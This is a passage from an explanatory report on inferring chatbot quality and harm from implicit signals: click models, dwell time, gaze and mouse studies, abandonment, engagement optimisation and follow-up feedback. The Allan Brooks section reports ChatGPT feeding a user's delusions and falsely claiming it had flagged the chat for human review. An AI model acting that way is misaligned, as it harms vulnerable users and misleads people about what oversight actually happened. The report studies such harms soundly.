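The logging policy determines which documents appear at which ranks, so it affects whether relevance is identifiable. Hager and colleagues proved that the policy does no further damage if relevance is identifiable and the model is correctly specified, meaning that its towers can match the true click probabilities exactly.

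During training, each prediction error is weighted by how often the logging policy showed that document at that rank. This weighting makes no difference if the model is correctly specified, because the model can reduce every error to zero. If the model is misspecified, some errors remain, and the logging policy influences which ones.

For instance, a news search engine might rank fresh articles higher, while the new model has no data on freshness. Fresh articles at the top would get more clicks than the model predicts, and the bias tower could fit the extra clicks by overestimating how much attention the top ranks get.

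Hager and colleagues tested this by training models on a million simulated searches, using documents from Microsoft's Bing search engine and varying how often the ranking was random. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the correct position bias from document features even if the ranking never changed. A version with a separate relevance score for each document recovered it only when there was some random reordering.

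They then made the model wrong in three ways. One version used a linear formula for relevance when the true relationship was not linear, and another used only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy had. In the third, the simulated engine sorted documents by experts' relevance labels, which the features can't fully predict. The estimates of position bias were off in all three cases, and they got worse as the rankings became less random. The same thing happened when the engine put the least relevant documents first, so the errors don't depend on the ranking being good.

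The paper used inverse propensity weighting as a partial remedy. The propensity here is the chance that the logging policy showed a document at a given rank, not the chance that a user looked at it. If a document appears first in 90% of searches and second in 10%, each observation at first rank gets a weight of 1.1 and each at second rank a weight of 10. With any amount of random reordering, this weighting removed the extra error due to the logging policy. It did not remove the error from using the wrong model, and it did nothing for fixed rankings, where each document could appear at only one rank.

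### The dispute over confounding

Hager and colleagues reproduced the decline in quality but rejected confounding as the explanation, because a two-tower model already takes both the document's features and its rank into account, which is the standard way to remove a confounder's effect. They traced the decline mainly to how Zhang and colleagues had simulated good rankings. Zhang and colleagues had sorted documents by expert labels, which in effect gave the simulated engine information about relevance that the model could not learn. When Hager and colleagues instead used an engine trained on the same features as the model, the decline was much smaller. On their conference poster, they call the earlier results "mostly a simulation artifact".

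The two accounts are closer than that phrase suggests. Zhang and colleagues also argued that when rank and relevance are correlated, many settings of the towers can fit the clicks equally well, so they too were describing a failure of identifiability. They also tested gradient reversal on a live web store rather than in a simulation. Real engines often use information that a new model lacks, such as undocumented business rules, so gradient reversal could have helped the store even if confounding was the wrong diagnosis. But like the live test on Gmail, this one measured only clicks.

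*Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) also provides some evidence, from Baidu's logs. It approximated Baidu's ranking and found that the approximation agreed with expert ratings better than a random order did, scoring 0.353 against 0.317, where 1 is perfect. The conditions for confounding were therefore present, and the proposed remedies should have helped if confounding was doing harm, but they didn't. An ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375, dropout lowered this to 0.369, and a version of Luo and colleagues' method scored 0.366, the same as a model with no correction.

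This is evidence against harmful confounding at Baidu, but it doesn't settle whether confounding is harmful in general. The researchers did not try gradient reversal, and the ranking was only slightly better than random, so it is a weak test of the effects of a strong logging policy.

A model that de Haan and Hager trained directly on expert ratings scored 0.539, far above all the models trained on clicks. It had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of documents and judgments as the test. But it also used much less data, and the size of the gap suggests that a modest number of direct judgments can be more useful than millions of clicks for predicting such judgments.

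Other researchers are still trying to keep bias out of relevance scores during training. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* describes a way to measure how much information about bias leaks into the scores and to penalise the model for it. This improved rankings on standard benchmarks. However, if several models fit the clicks equally well, the assumptions behind a penalty determine which one is chosen, and the clicks can't be used to check that choice.

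### Relative relevance and absolute rates

Even in a connected graph, the constant C remains unknown. In the example, moving A to second place showed that A and B are equally relevant, but not how relevant they are. If everyone looks at first place and half of users look at second, the click rates imply that both results are relevant to 40% of users. If half look at first place and a quarter look at second, the same click rates imply that both are relevant to 80%.

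Two-tower models also leave a constant undetermined, but it is added to the scores instead of multiplying them. Engineers usually choose its value by setting the bias score for the first position to zero, a convention that doesn't measure how many users look there.

As with propensities, the missing constant doesn't affect ranking, but it is needed to calculate an absolute rate, such as the share of an assistant's responses that were harmful. To find the true relevance of A and B, an analyst would need information from outside the click log, such as an eye-tracking study of how many users look at the result in first place, or direct judgments of relevance from a random sample of users.

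## Reading time: a study of gaze and mouse movement

Chat logs often record how long a user spent on a reply. Search companies have used similar data for about twenty years because the time a user spends on a page, unlike a click, partly depends on what they found there.

### The 30-second rule

Search researchers often count a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. They trace the rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), which collected people's ratings through a browser plug-in as they searched. The searchers' behaviour correlated strongly with their satisfaction.

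Other studies found a less clear link. *Display time as implicit feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004) reported great variation between people in a small user study. Kelly later told an audience at Google that there was "no direct relationship between display time and usefulness", according to the blog post *using dwell times for search relevance* (2008). *Using dwell time as an implicit measure of usefulness in different task types* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2011) found that dwell time predicted usefulness acceptably for factual tasks but poorly for intellectual ones. Many people ask chatbots for explanations or advice, which probably resemble intellectual tasks more than fact-finding.

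*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples of clicks that the 30-second rule would misclassify. One user spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and the click was labelled "dissatisfied". Another spent 19 seconds on an easy page about what to serve with chicken parmesan, and the click was labelled "satisfied".

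Kim and colleagues therefore estimated separate thresholds for different kinds of page. A click became more likely to be satisfied than not after about 160 seconds on an easy page, 175 seconds on a moderate one and more than 200 seconds on a difficult one. These thresholds are much longer than 30 seconds, partly because the sample contained equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. Assessors who judged a random sample from the same search engine rated 83% of clicks as satisfied, and with that mix the thresholds would be much shorter. The satisfaction labels were also rough, since the researchers assumed that a user who rephrased the query afterwards was dissatisfied.

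They then tested their predictions on 3,204 clicks that assessors had judged, half of them as satisfied. A classifier that used only dwell time was right 56.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One that used only information about the query and the page was right 73.7% of the time, and adding the raw dwell time raised this to 74.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Accuracy reached about 81% when the classifier could compare each dwell time with the times typical of similar pages. Some of that gain probably came from the pages rather than the users' timing, because five of the eleven new measures leave out the user's actual dwell time.

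### An experiment with chat readers

Chatbot researchers had little comparable data until Chang and colleagues built IFLLM, a dataset of how people read chatbot responses. They recruited 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and these workers asked 1,336 questions in all.

Each worker chose topics from a list of Wikipedia pages, which the researchers had picked to cover things people would probably have heard of without knowing much about them. For each topic, the worker had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. For 695 of the questions, the website showed replies from two language models side by side, and the worker chose the better one. For the other 641, it showed a single reply, which the worker scored from 1 to 5. After the first question, the worker also compared each single reply with the previous one.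 Meanwhile, software used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking, and recorded that point and the mouse position about ten times a second.

Some workers read the reply steadily to the end, some turned back partway through, and some barely read it at all.

### Position effects in chat

A chatbot user may see a reply without reading all of it. In IFLLM, workers concentrated on the early part of long replies. Suppose an assistant recommends a dose of a painkiller at the top of a long reply and warns people with weak kidneys at the end. A patient might read the dose and miss the warning, and nobody could tell from the dwell time for the whole reply.

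Developers can't shuffle an explanation's sentences without ruining it, but they could measure the effect of the warning's position with an A/B test that puts the warning first for some users and last for others.

When two replies appeared side by side, workers read the left one faster. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right reply and slightly below the opening words of the left one. Randomising which side each reply appears on corrects for these differences on average. For example, if any reply got 20 seconds of reading on the left and 26 on the right, a model whose replies always appeared on the right would seem to hold readers' attention six seconds longer than one whose replies always appeared on the left. If each model's replies appeared on each side half the time, both models would average 23 seconds.

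Chang and colleagues assigned models to the two boxes at random, so the side a reply appeared on should not bias their comparisons between models. But an analyst inferring which reply a particular user preferred would still have to allow for the side.

The order of a conversation also affects which replies workers prefer. Workers who saw single replies preferred the current reply to the previous one in 70% of comparisons. Later replies may have been better because the questions had become more specific, or workers may have favoured the reply they had just read. Researchers cannot randomise this order, because each question may depend on the replies before it.

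### Predicting preferences

Chang and colleagues computed more than a hundred features from each recording, such as how long the worker looked at each reply and how far down the reply the mouse moved. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which reply the worker preferred. For comparison, they trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to predict preferences from the text alone. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

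| Information used | Left or right reply (695 comparisons) | Current or previous reply (248 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| All behaviour features | 60.7% | not reported |
| Selected features, gaze only | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Selected features, mouse only | 62.7% | 60.9% |
| Selected features, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 62.9% |

(The behaviour rows also include the lengths of the question and the replies.)

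The better reply was hard to identify from the text alone. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on these workers' choices, picked it only 53.0% of the time. The researchers had deliberately used popular models whose replies seldom contain errors that a newcomer to the topic would spot.

The most useful features included reading time and how far the worker read. Workers tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and to finish reading it. The effect of reading further levelled off once a worker had read a lot.

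Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, mainly because of long replies. To scroll through a long reply, workers had to move the mouse into its text box, so the mouse tended to follow their eyes. With short replies, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Website developers can also record mouse movements far more easily than they can get access to a webcam.

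The random forest was much worse at judging a reply by itself, explaining only about 5% of the variation in scores from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues note that workers rarely changed their scores within a session and that some may have scored more generously than others. Whatever the reason, the result is discouraging for ordinary chat, where users normally see one reply at a time. The 62.9% for comparisons with the previous reply came from data the researchers had balanced. Before balancing, always guessing "current" would have been right 70% of the time.

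### Is the 64% inflated?

The main result is the rise from 55.5% to 64.2% for replies shown side by side, which Chang and colleagues measured by cross-validation. They divided the comparisons into five parts, trained the random forest on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

The researchers used the test comparisons to help build the predictor, which they should not have done. They first trained a random forest on all the data, kept the 50 most useful features, and only then ran the cross-validation. Some features may have been kept because they happened to fit the comparisons later used for testing.

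*Molecular signatures from omics data*, a guide to finding disease markers in biological data, warns that selecting features this way can give a perfect score even when the labels are random. IFLLM is less vulnerable than biological datasets, which often have far more features than samples. But the selection seems to inflate the scores of weak predictions most. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, researchers used brain scans to predict people's age and their attention problems. Selecting features on all the data raised the correlation between predicted and actual age, which was already strong, by only 0.03. For attention problems, it raised the correlation from 0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. Preferences in IFLLM are also hard to predict, so there is good reason to distrust the 64.2%.

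The paper also reports a result without this problem. With all the features, the random forest scored 60.7%, which reduces the improvement over text from almost nine percentage points to about five. Removing useless features can legitimately improve a predictor, so proper feature selection might have raised the score somewhat above 60.7%. With 695 comparisons, the typical random error in each figure is about two points, so the five-point advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

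The results may also be inflated if the same people appear in the training and test data. Chang and colleagues do not describe keeping all of a worker's comparisons in the same set, and 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed such errors and found them in 294 papers across 17 fields.

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured how much this can matter. They trained random forests to recognise activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from a smartphone's motion sensors. When records from the same people were in both the training and test data, the error rate was about 2%. When the test data came only from new people, the error rate ranged from about 7% to 27%, depending mostly on how many people were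 in the training data.

A similar effect is plausible in IFLLM, since one worker might habitually rest the mouse on the better reply while another leaves it in a corner. A random forest could learn these habits from some of a worker's comparisons and use them to predict the rest. Giving the forest an input that identified which of the five most active workers had made a comparison did not improve its predictions, which is some evidence against a large effect. Only a test on new workers would be conclusive. For an app whose users return every day, though, learning individual habits would be a legitimate advantage.

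### Paid workers and ordinary users

Even a flawless test would describe people under unusual conditions. The workers had to rate each reply before they could ask another question, so they had a reason to compare the two replies carefully, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes the first paragraph can stop reading. The 90-second minimum also removed the shortest visits, and workers who finished early may have spent the remaining time looking at replies that no longer interested them.

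Some of the signal may have come from the act of rating. Many features have two versions, one that covers the whole recording and one that leaves out the periods when the worker seemed to be rating or typing. Chang and colleagues had to estimate those periods, so even the second version may still include movements that people made only because they had to give a rating.

The quality checks also made the sample less like ordinary users. The researchers looked for workers who had seen too little of the text or rarely looked at the replies, and removed 24 workers after also checking their summaries of the conversations. This makes sense in an experiment, but real logs include many users who skim.

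More importantly for harm, the random forest learned to predict which reply a worker preferred. The workers mostly asked about unfamiliar topics and were told to ask non-factual questions, so they often couldn't recognise a mistake. Nobody checked the accuracy of the replies they compared. If a worker lingered over a well-written falsehood and then preferred it, the prediction "preferred" would count as correct.

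### Training on the predictions

Chang and colleagues also tested whether their predictions could improve language models. They trained eight small models with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the small models' replies to 300 new questions before and after this training, on a scale from 1 to 10.

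Preferences predicted from text raised the average score by 0.12 points, and those predicted from mouse movement raised it by 0.35. The most accurate predictor, which used both mouse and gaze, raised it by only 0.19, so better prediction of preferences did not guarantee a better model. The researchers suspect that this predictor had fitted noise in the gaze data. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in which test questions were used.

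The workers' own choices produced a gain of just 0.11, which is odd because the random forest was trained to predict those choices. This may be because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions, while the workers' choices came with no measure of confidence and required a different version of the method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are more informative than asking people.

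The mouse-trained models also wrote replies about 11% shorter than before, so they had not simply learned to write more.

A small follow-up came closer to measuring quality. It compared one model's answers to 30 questions before and after the model was trained on preferences predicted from mouse movement and gaze. Paid workers searched the internet for evidence about one claim in each answer, then rated the answers. They rated the later answers significantly higher for relevance and overall quality. Ratings for factual accuracy also rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

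### What a long reading time can mean

Suppose four patients ask about a painkiller, and each sends another message 60 seconds after the reply begins to appear. The first is interested and reads every word. The second is confused and reads one paragraph three times. The third compares the dose with the leaflet in the packet, and the fourth leaves to answer the door. The log records the same dwell time for all four. A short dwell time is also ambiguous, since the patient might have quickly found the answer or given up on the reply.

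Part of the 60 seconds may not be reading time. Chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it, so a slow server can lengthen dwell times. The time until the next message also includes typing. A developer can subtract the generation time, record when typing starts, and check whether the chat window is active. Mouse movements may help identify the patient at the door. But none of these measurements shows whether someone is rereading out of interest or confusion, and the patient with the leaflet may look much like the one who left in the data.

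The patient who checks the dose against the leaflet matters most for inferring harm. They might suspect an error, or they might be careful with every medicine. If the dose is wrong, the leaflet might prevent the harm, so a long dwell time could accompany a better outcome than a short one.

Length is a further complication, because longer replies take longer to read and people often prefer them. Some of the features in IFLLM are closely tied to length. For instance, a reader can't reach the 2,000th character of an 800-character reply. Dividing reading time by the number of words is one way to adjust for length, but it can reverse the conclusion.

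Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a dedicated eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of chatbot replies in a laboratory. They classed the replies as preferred or rejected using the original raters' preferences from another project. The preferred replies were longer, but readers spent slightly more time per word on the rejected ones. For example, with invented numbers, a preferred reply of 70 words at 0.50 seconds per word takes 35 seconds, while a rejected reply of 45 words at 0.56 seconds per word takes about 25. An analyst who treats longer reading as a sign of preference would therefore pick the preferred reply by total time but the rejected one by time per word.

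The extra time per word might reflect confusion or awkward writing. It could also reflect length, because dividing by the number of words doesn't fully remove the effect of length if people skim more when they have more to read. Difficulty would still matter too, as it did for the web pages Kim and colleagues studied.

Adjusting reading time for the length of a reply can remove useful information. A reply might take longer to read because it includes a warning about weak kidneys, and an analyst who adjusts for length would discard the extra time a patient spent reading the warning.

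## Leaving and staying: abandoned searches and long chats

Reading time gives some evidence of how a user treated a reply, but often an analyst knows only whether the user left or carried on. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) reports that search companies initially took leaving without a click as a sign of dissatisfaction. Some chatbot developers have similarly assumed that users who carry on are satisfied. Both assumptions are wrong often enough to mislead analysts.

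### Searches that end without a click

Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" into Google sees the exchange rate on the results page and has no reason to click anything. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called it good abandonment when a user leaves because the results page has already met their need. To estimate how common it was, they sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs for one week in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

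The researchers worked at Google but couldn't ask these users what they had wanted, so they read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A results page can't satisfy someone who types "free ringtones", for example, because that person presumably wants to download one. In the US, they judged that 54.8% of abandoned queries from phones and 31.8% from computers were answerable. The figures were 49.8% and 23.3% in China, and 32.3% and 19.0% in Japan. They also judged that the pages Google had returned clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of those from computers.

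Li and colleagues described the share of answerable queries as an upper bound on good abandonment, but one of their footnotes suggests that good abandonment could exceed it. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui" to find out which university the letters stood for. He found the answer on the results page and put his phone away. Under the study's rules, that query was a request for the university's website, so it would have counted as a failure.

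### Detecting good abandonment

Seven years later, *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) tried to identify good abandonment from behaviour. The researchers asked 60 people, mostly young computer scientists, to do five small tasks on a phone, such as finding the score of a recent game, and to rate their satisfaction after each one. They had complete data for 461 abandoned queries and classed about a third of them as satisfied.

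They also took abandoned queries from the logs of a digital assistant. Paid judges looked at each query, a screenshot of the results and the user's previous and next queries, then guessed whether the user had been satisfied. The table shows how often different rules agreed with these two sets of labels.

| Rule for abandoned queries | User study (461 queries) | Assistant's logs (3,489 queries) |
|---|---|---|
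| Always dissatisfied | 68% | 55% |
| Satisfied unless the user rephrased | 61% | 53% |
| Classifier using queries and session history | 73% | 64% |
| Same classifier plus scrolling and viewing times | 75% | 68% |

The rule that people who leave without rephrasing are satisfied did worse than assuming that everyone was dissatisfied. In the user study, only 45% of the queries it labelled as satisfied actually were. The best classifier did better than always assuming dissatisfaction, by seven points in the user study and thirteen in the logs. Two judges looking at the same query from the logs agreed only 73% of the time, so no classifier could have matched those labels perfectly.

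The total time users spent on the results page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction in either dataset. Satisfied users did tend to spend longer on the boxes that contained direct answers, while dissatisfied users swiped more and saw more of the ordinary results, but all these correlations were weak.

Rephrasing had the strongest correlation with satisfaction in the user study, at −0.35, but this was partly a result of the labelling method. Participants rated whole tasks, so the researchers had to assign labels to individual queries. If a participant was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled the last query as satisfied and all earlier ones as dissatisfied. Any signal that the user had searched again was therefore bound to look like a good predictor of dissatisfaction.

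### Why the end of a chat is harder to interpret

The query can help an analyst interpret an abandoned search, since "1 USD in GBP" needs only a short answer and "free ringtones" needs a click. In chat, the reply is usually all the user came for, so almost any conversation could reasonably end after almost any reply. A chat app could record scrolling and viewing times, as Williams and colleagues did, which might identify people who left without reading the answer. But their classifier learned to predict satisfaction, and users leave the same way whether the answer that satisfied them was right or wrong.

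Suppose 1,000 patients with weak kidneys ask about a painkiller, and the assistant gives 100 of them a wrong dose. Thirty of those 100 notice the error. Half of them object in the chat, and the other half leave to phone a pharmacist. Of the patients who believe their answer, 80% leave without writing again, whether the dose is right or wrong.

Of the 791 patients who left, 71 (9%) had received a wrong dose. The share among all patients was 10%, so learning that a patient left hardly changes the odds of a wrong dose. Even the direction of the change depends on something the log doesn't record. If all thirty patients who noticed the error had phoned a pharmacist instead of objecting, 10.7% of those who left would have received a wrong dose, and leaving would have been a faint sign of error rather than success.

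### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

If leaving is hard to interpret, a developer might hope to learn more from users who stay. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online. The data contained 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot and as many from users, sent between August 2022 and January 2023.

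The researchers labelled BlenderBot's messages by what happened later in each conversation. Under one rule, a message was good if the user replied and bad if they didn't. This rule is the opposite of good abandonment, but it makes more sense for small talk than for a question about a dose. Under other rules, a message was good if the user's next message had at least 20 words, or if it had at least five words and software classed its tone as joyful.

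For each rule, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation before the user's next message. They then had BlenderBot write 20 possible replies and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of being good. Paid workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 checked about 200 replies of each kind for controversial or unfriendly content.

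| Reply chosen to make the user | Workers preferred usual / new reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (BlenderBot's usual reply) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Write back | 33.0% / 32.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Write at least 20 words | 31.0% / 43.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Respond joyfully | 27.0% / 36.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

(The remaining comparisons were ties.)

Choosing replies that would make users write back produced the most controversial replies, and people did not prefer them. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke users into answering. Aiming for joyful responses halved the share of controversial replies, and the workers preferred the results. However, the researchers warn that a chatbot trained this way might avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or a user's bad day.

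With samples of this size, the fall in controversial replies is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 17.0% to 24.5% is less certain, and the rises in unfriendliness could easily be due to chance. The experiment is also limited evidence about long conversations. The researchers tried labelling messages by how much the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, but dropped the idea because their classifiers predicted this correctly less than 60% of the time, when guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They also didn't put the new versions online to test whether people talked for longer.

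BlenderBot had about three billion parameters and was far less capable than current chatbots. The newer *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers optimised for engagement over 15 rounds in 15 months. Engagement rose strongly over nine months after launch, while the chatbot's violations of its instructions fell by 78%. This suggests that a developer can train a chatbot for engagement without making it worse at following instructions, at least with careful monitoring. But a chatbot can be engaging and follow its instructions without benefiting its users.

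### Time spent and loneliness

To find out whether heavy use is good for people, researchers have to ask about their lives outside the chat. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did so in a four-week trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), which made nine groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

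Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that interferes with life ("problematic use"). Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from about one minute to nearly 28.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse results on all four measures. In a regression that adjusted for age, gender and each person's earlier score, the coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use, all highly significant. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten groups by total usage, the heaviest users socialised less by the end of the trial and had become more dependent.

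However, the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the link between time and outcomes may be confounded. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier at the end, even if the conversations helped a little. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't remove the effect of a later break-up. The baseline scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, when the chatbot could already have affected them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, also describes the link between daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation, not a causal effect.

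Adjusting for time also complicates the randomised comparisons. After this adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But the voices also made people talk for longer. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group but keener than most of the text group. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore compares different sorts of people, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of voice.

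The group with the engaging voice spent more time chatting than the text group, but OpenAI reports that it didn't end up worse off, which is also some evidence against a large effect of time. This evidence is weak because the difference was less than two minutes a day and the voice might have had benefits that offset any harm. A direct test would randomly ask some participants to chat for five minutes a day and others for twenty.

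The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less, but the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

### Wanting to come back

A later trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, kept the amount of use roughly equal and varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of the Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions sound warm and eager to bond and others cool and formal, then assigned people to versions at random.

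In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and, after four weeks, about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional health was no better than that of people with the cooler versions, and any difference in their social lives was too small to distinguish from chance.

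About 23% of all participants came to enjoy the chatbot less while becoming more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a cooler one would add one person to this group. In an ordinary app, such people might return more and more often, and a developer who counted visits would conclude that they were increasingly satisfied. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers set the timetable and mostly recorded what people said they wanted. It also can't isolate the effect of a month's use, because the researchers compared people who used the chatbot for a month with people who had only one conversation, but didn't assign them to these groups at random.

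### The Allan Brooks transcripts

These trials studied fairly ordinary users over a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about rare and severe harm. Researchers have mostly relied on individual cases to study such harm. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025) analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks, who used ChatGPT heavily for nearly a month in spring 2025 during a delusional episode. The transcripts run to more than a million words.

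ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands, and it urged him to alert government agencies. Brooks kept replying, and the simplest of Pang and colleagues' rules would count every message he replied to as good.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience. One of the replies encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. Judged by his usage alone, he would have looked like an unusually committed customer before that point.

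Brooks's case shows that someone can keep using a chatbot when it isn't doing them good, but a single case can't show how often heavy use goes with harm. Adler received the transcripts through a New York Times reporter who had written about Brooks because things had gone wrong. Someone who wrote a million words to ChatGPT while drafting novels would probably not have been profiled. The transcripts also show what ChatGPT told Brooks, but not what he would have believed without it.

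For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to send and receive them. The study included only people who reported harm, so it can't show whether harmful conversations are longer than harmless ones.

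Heavy use alone would be a poor warning sign of delusion, even if everyone in a delusional episode used a chatbot heavily. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant as much as Brooks did, and 20 of them are delusional. Flagging heavy use would catch all 20, but also 9,980 people who are not delusional. The text of the conversations was more informative in Brooks's case, since Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him.

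## Rephrasing and complaints: follow-up messages in chat logs

A user's next message can reveal more than the fact that the user stayed, because it may contain an objection, a correction or thanks. Engineers of voice assistants used such messages before chatbots became popular. For example, Verma and Murari used them to study Amazon's Alexa in *Interpreting Voice Assistant Interaction Quality From Unprompted User Feedback*. In one failure described in *IQ-Net*, the assistant couldn't find "three little ducks" and the user asked for "five little ducks" instead. But if the assistant agrees to play a song and the user repeats the request two minutes later, *IQ-Net* counts the first response as a success.

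### Five kinds of follow-up

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort users' reactions into five kinds, using a scheme they first published in 2024. The table applies the scheme to invented messages from the patient who asks about a painkiller. Each message could follow an answer that gave the right dose or a wrong one.

| Kind of follow-up | What the patient might write | If the dose was wrong | If the dose was right |
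|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant the most I can take with bad kidneys" | The reply ignored the kidneys | The patient wanted a higher dose |
| Correction | "No, the leaflet says one tablet, not two" | The patient caught the error | The patient misread the leaflet |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong" | The patient suspects an error | The patient is mistaken |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The patient has doubts | The patient is careful |
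| Praise | "Great, thanks" | The patient believes the error | The patient is satisfied |

The scheme treats the first four kinds as negative feedback. A new question or ordinary conversation counts as no feedback.

Researchers apply these labels in different ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use "clarification" for messages that express doubt or ask the assistant to check its answer. Liu and colleagues adopted the same scheme but use the label for requests for information that the response left out. They give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of implicit feedback, since it implies the first plot fell short. *Reading Between the Lines* counts a developer as satisfied if they move smoothly on to a next step, such as asking for comments on a new function. A request for an addition can therefore count for or against a response, depending on whether the analyst thinks the user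 expected it in the first response.

Some signs of satisfaction are especially unreliable as evidence that a response was harmless. *WildFeedback* (2024), which describes a way to train chatbots on users' reactions, counts "compliance" as a sign of satisfaction, meaning that the user follows the assistant's suggestions. A patient who is told to take two tablets and replies "Thanks, taking two now" would show both gratitude and compliance. If two tablets are too many, that reply is the best evidence in the log that the patient is about to be harmed by the answer.

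### How often users react

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat contains conversations from people who let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, so its users have more reason to comment on the answers.

Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

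kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers' kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 for its exact kind. People can therefore apply the scheme fairly consistently, at least if they have discussed it beforehand.

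Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In LMSYS, it appeared in 58% of users' second messages and 96% of those from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the share rose from 88% to 99%. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

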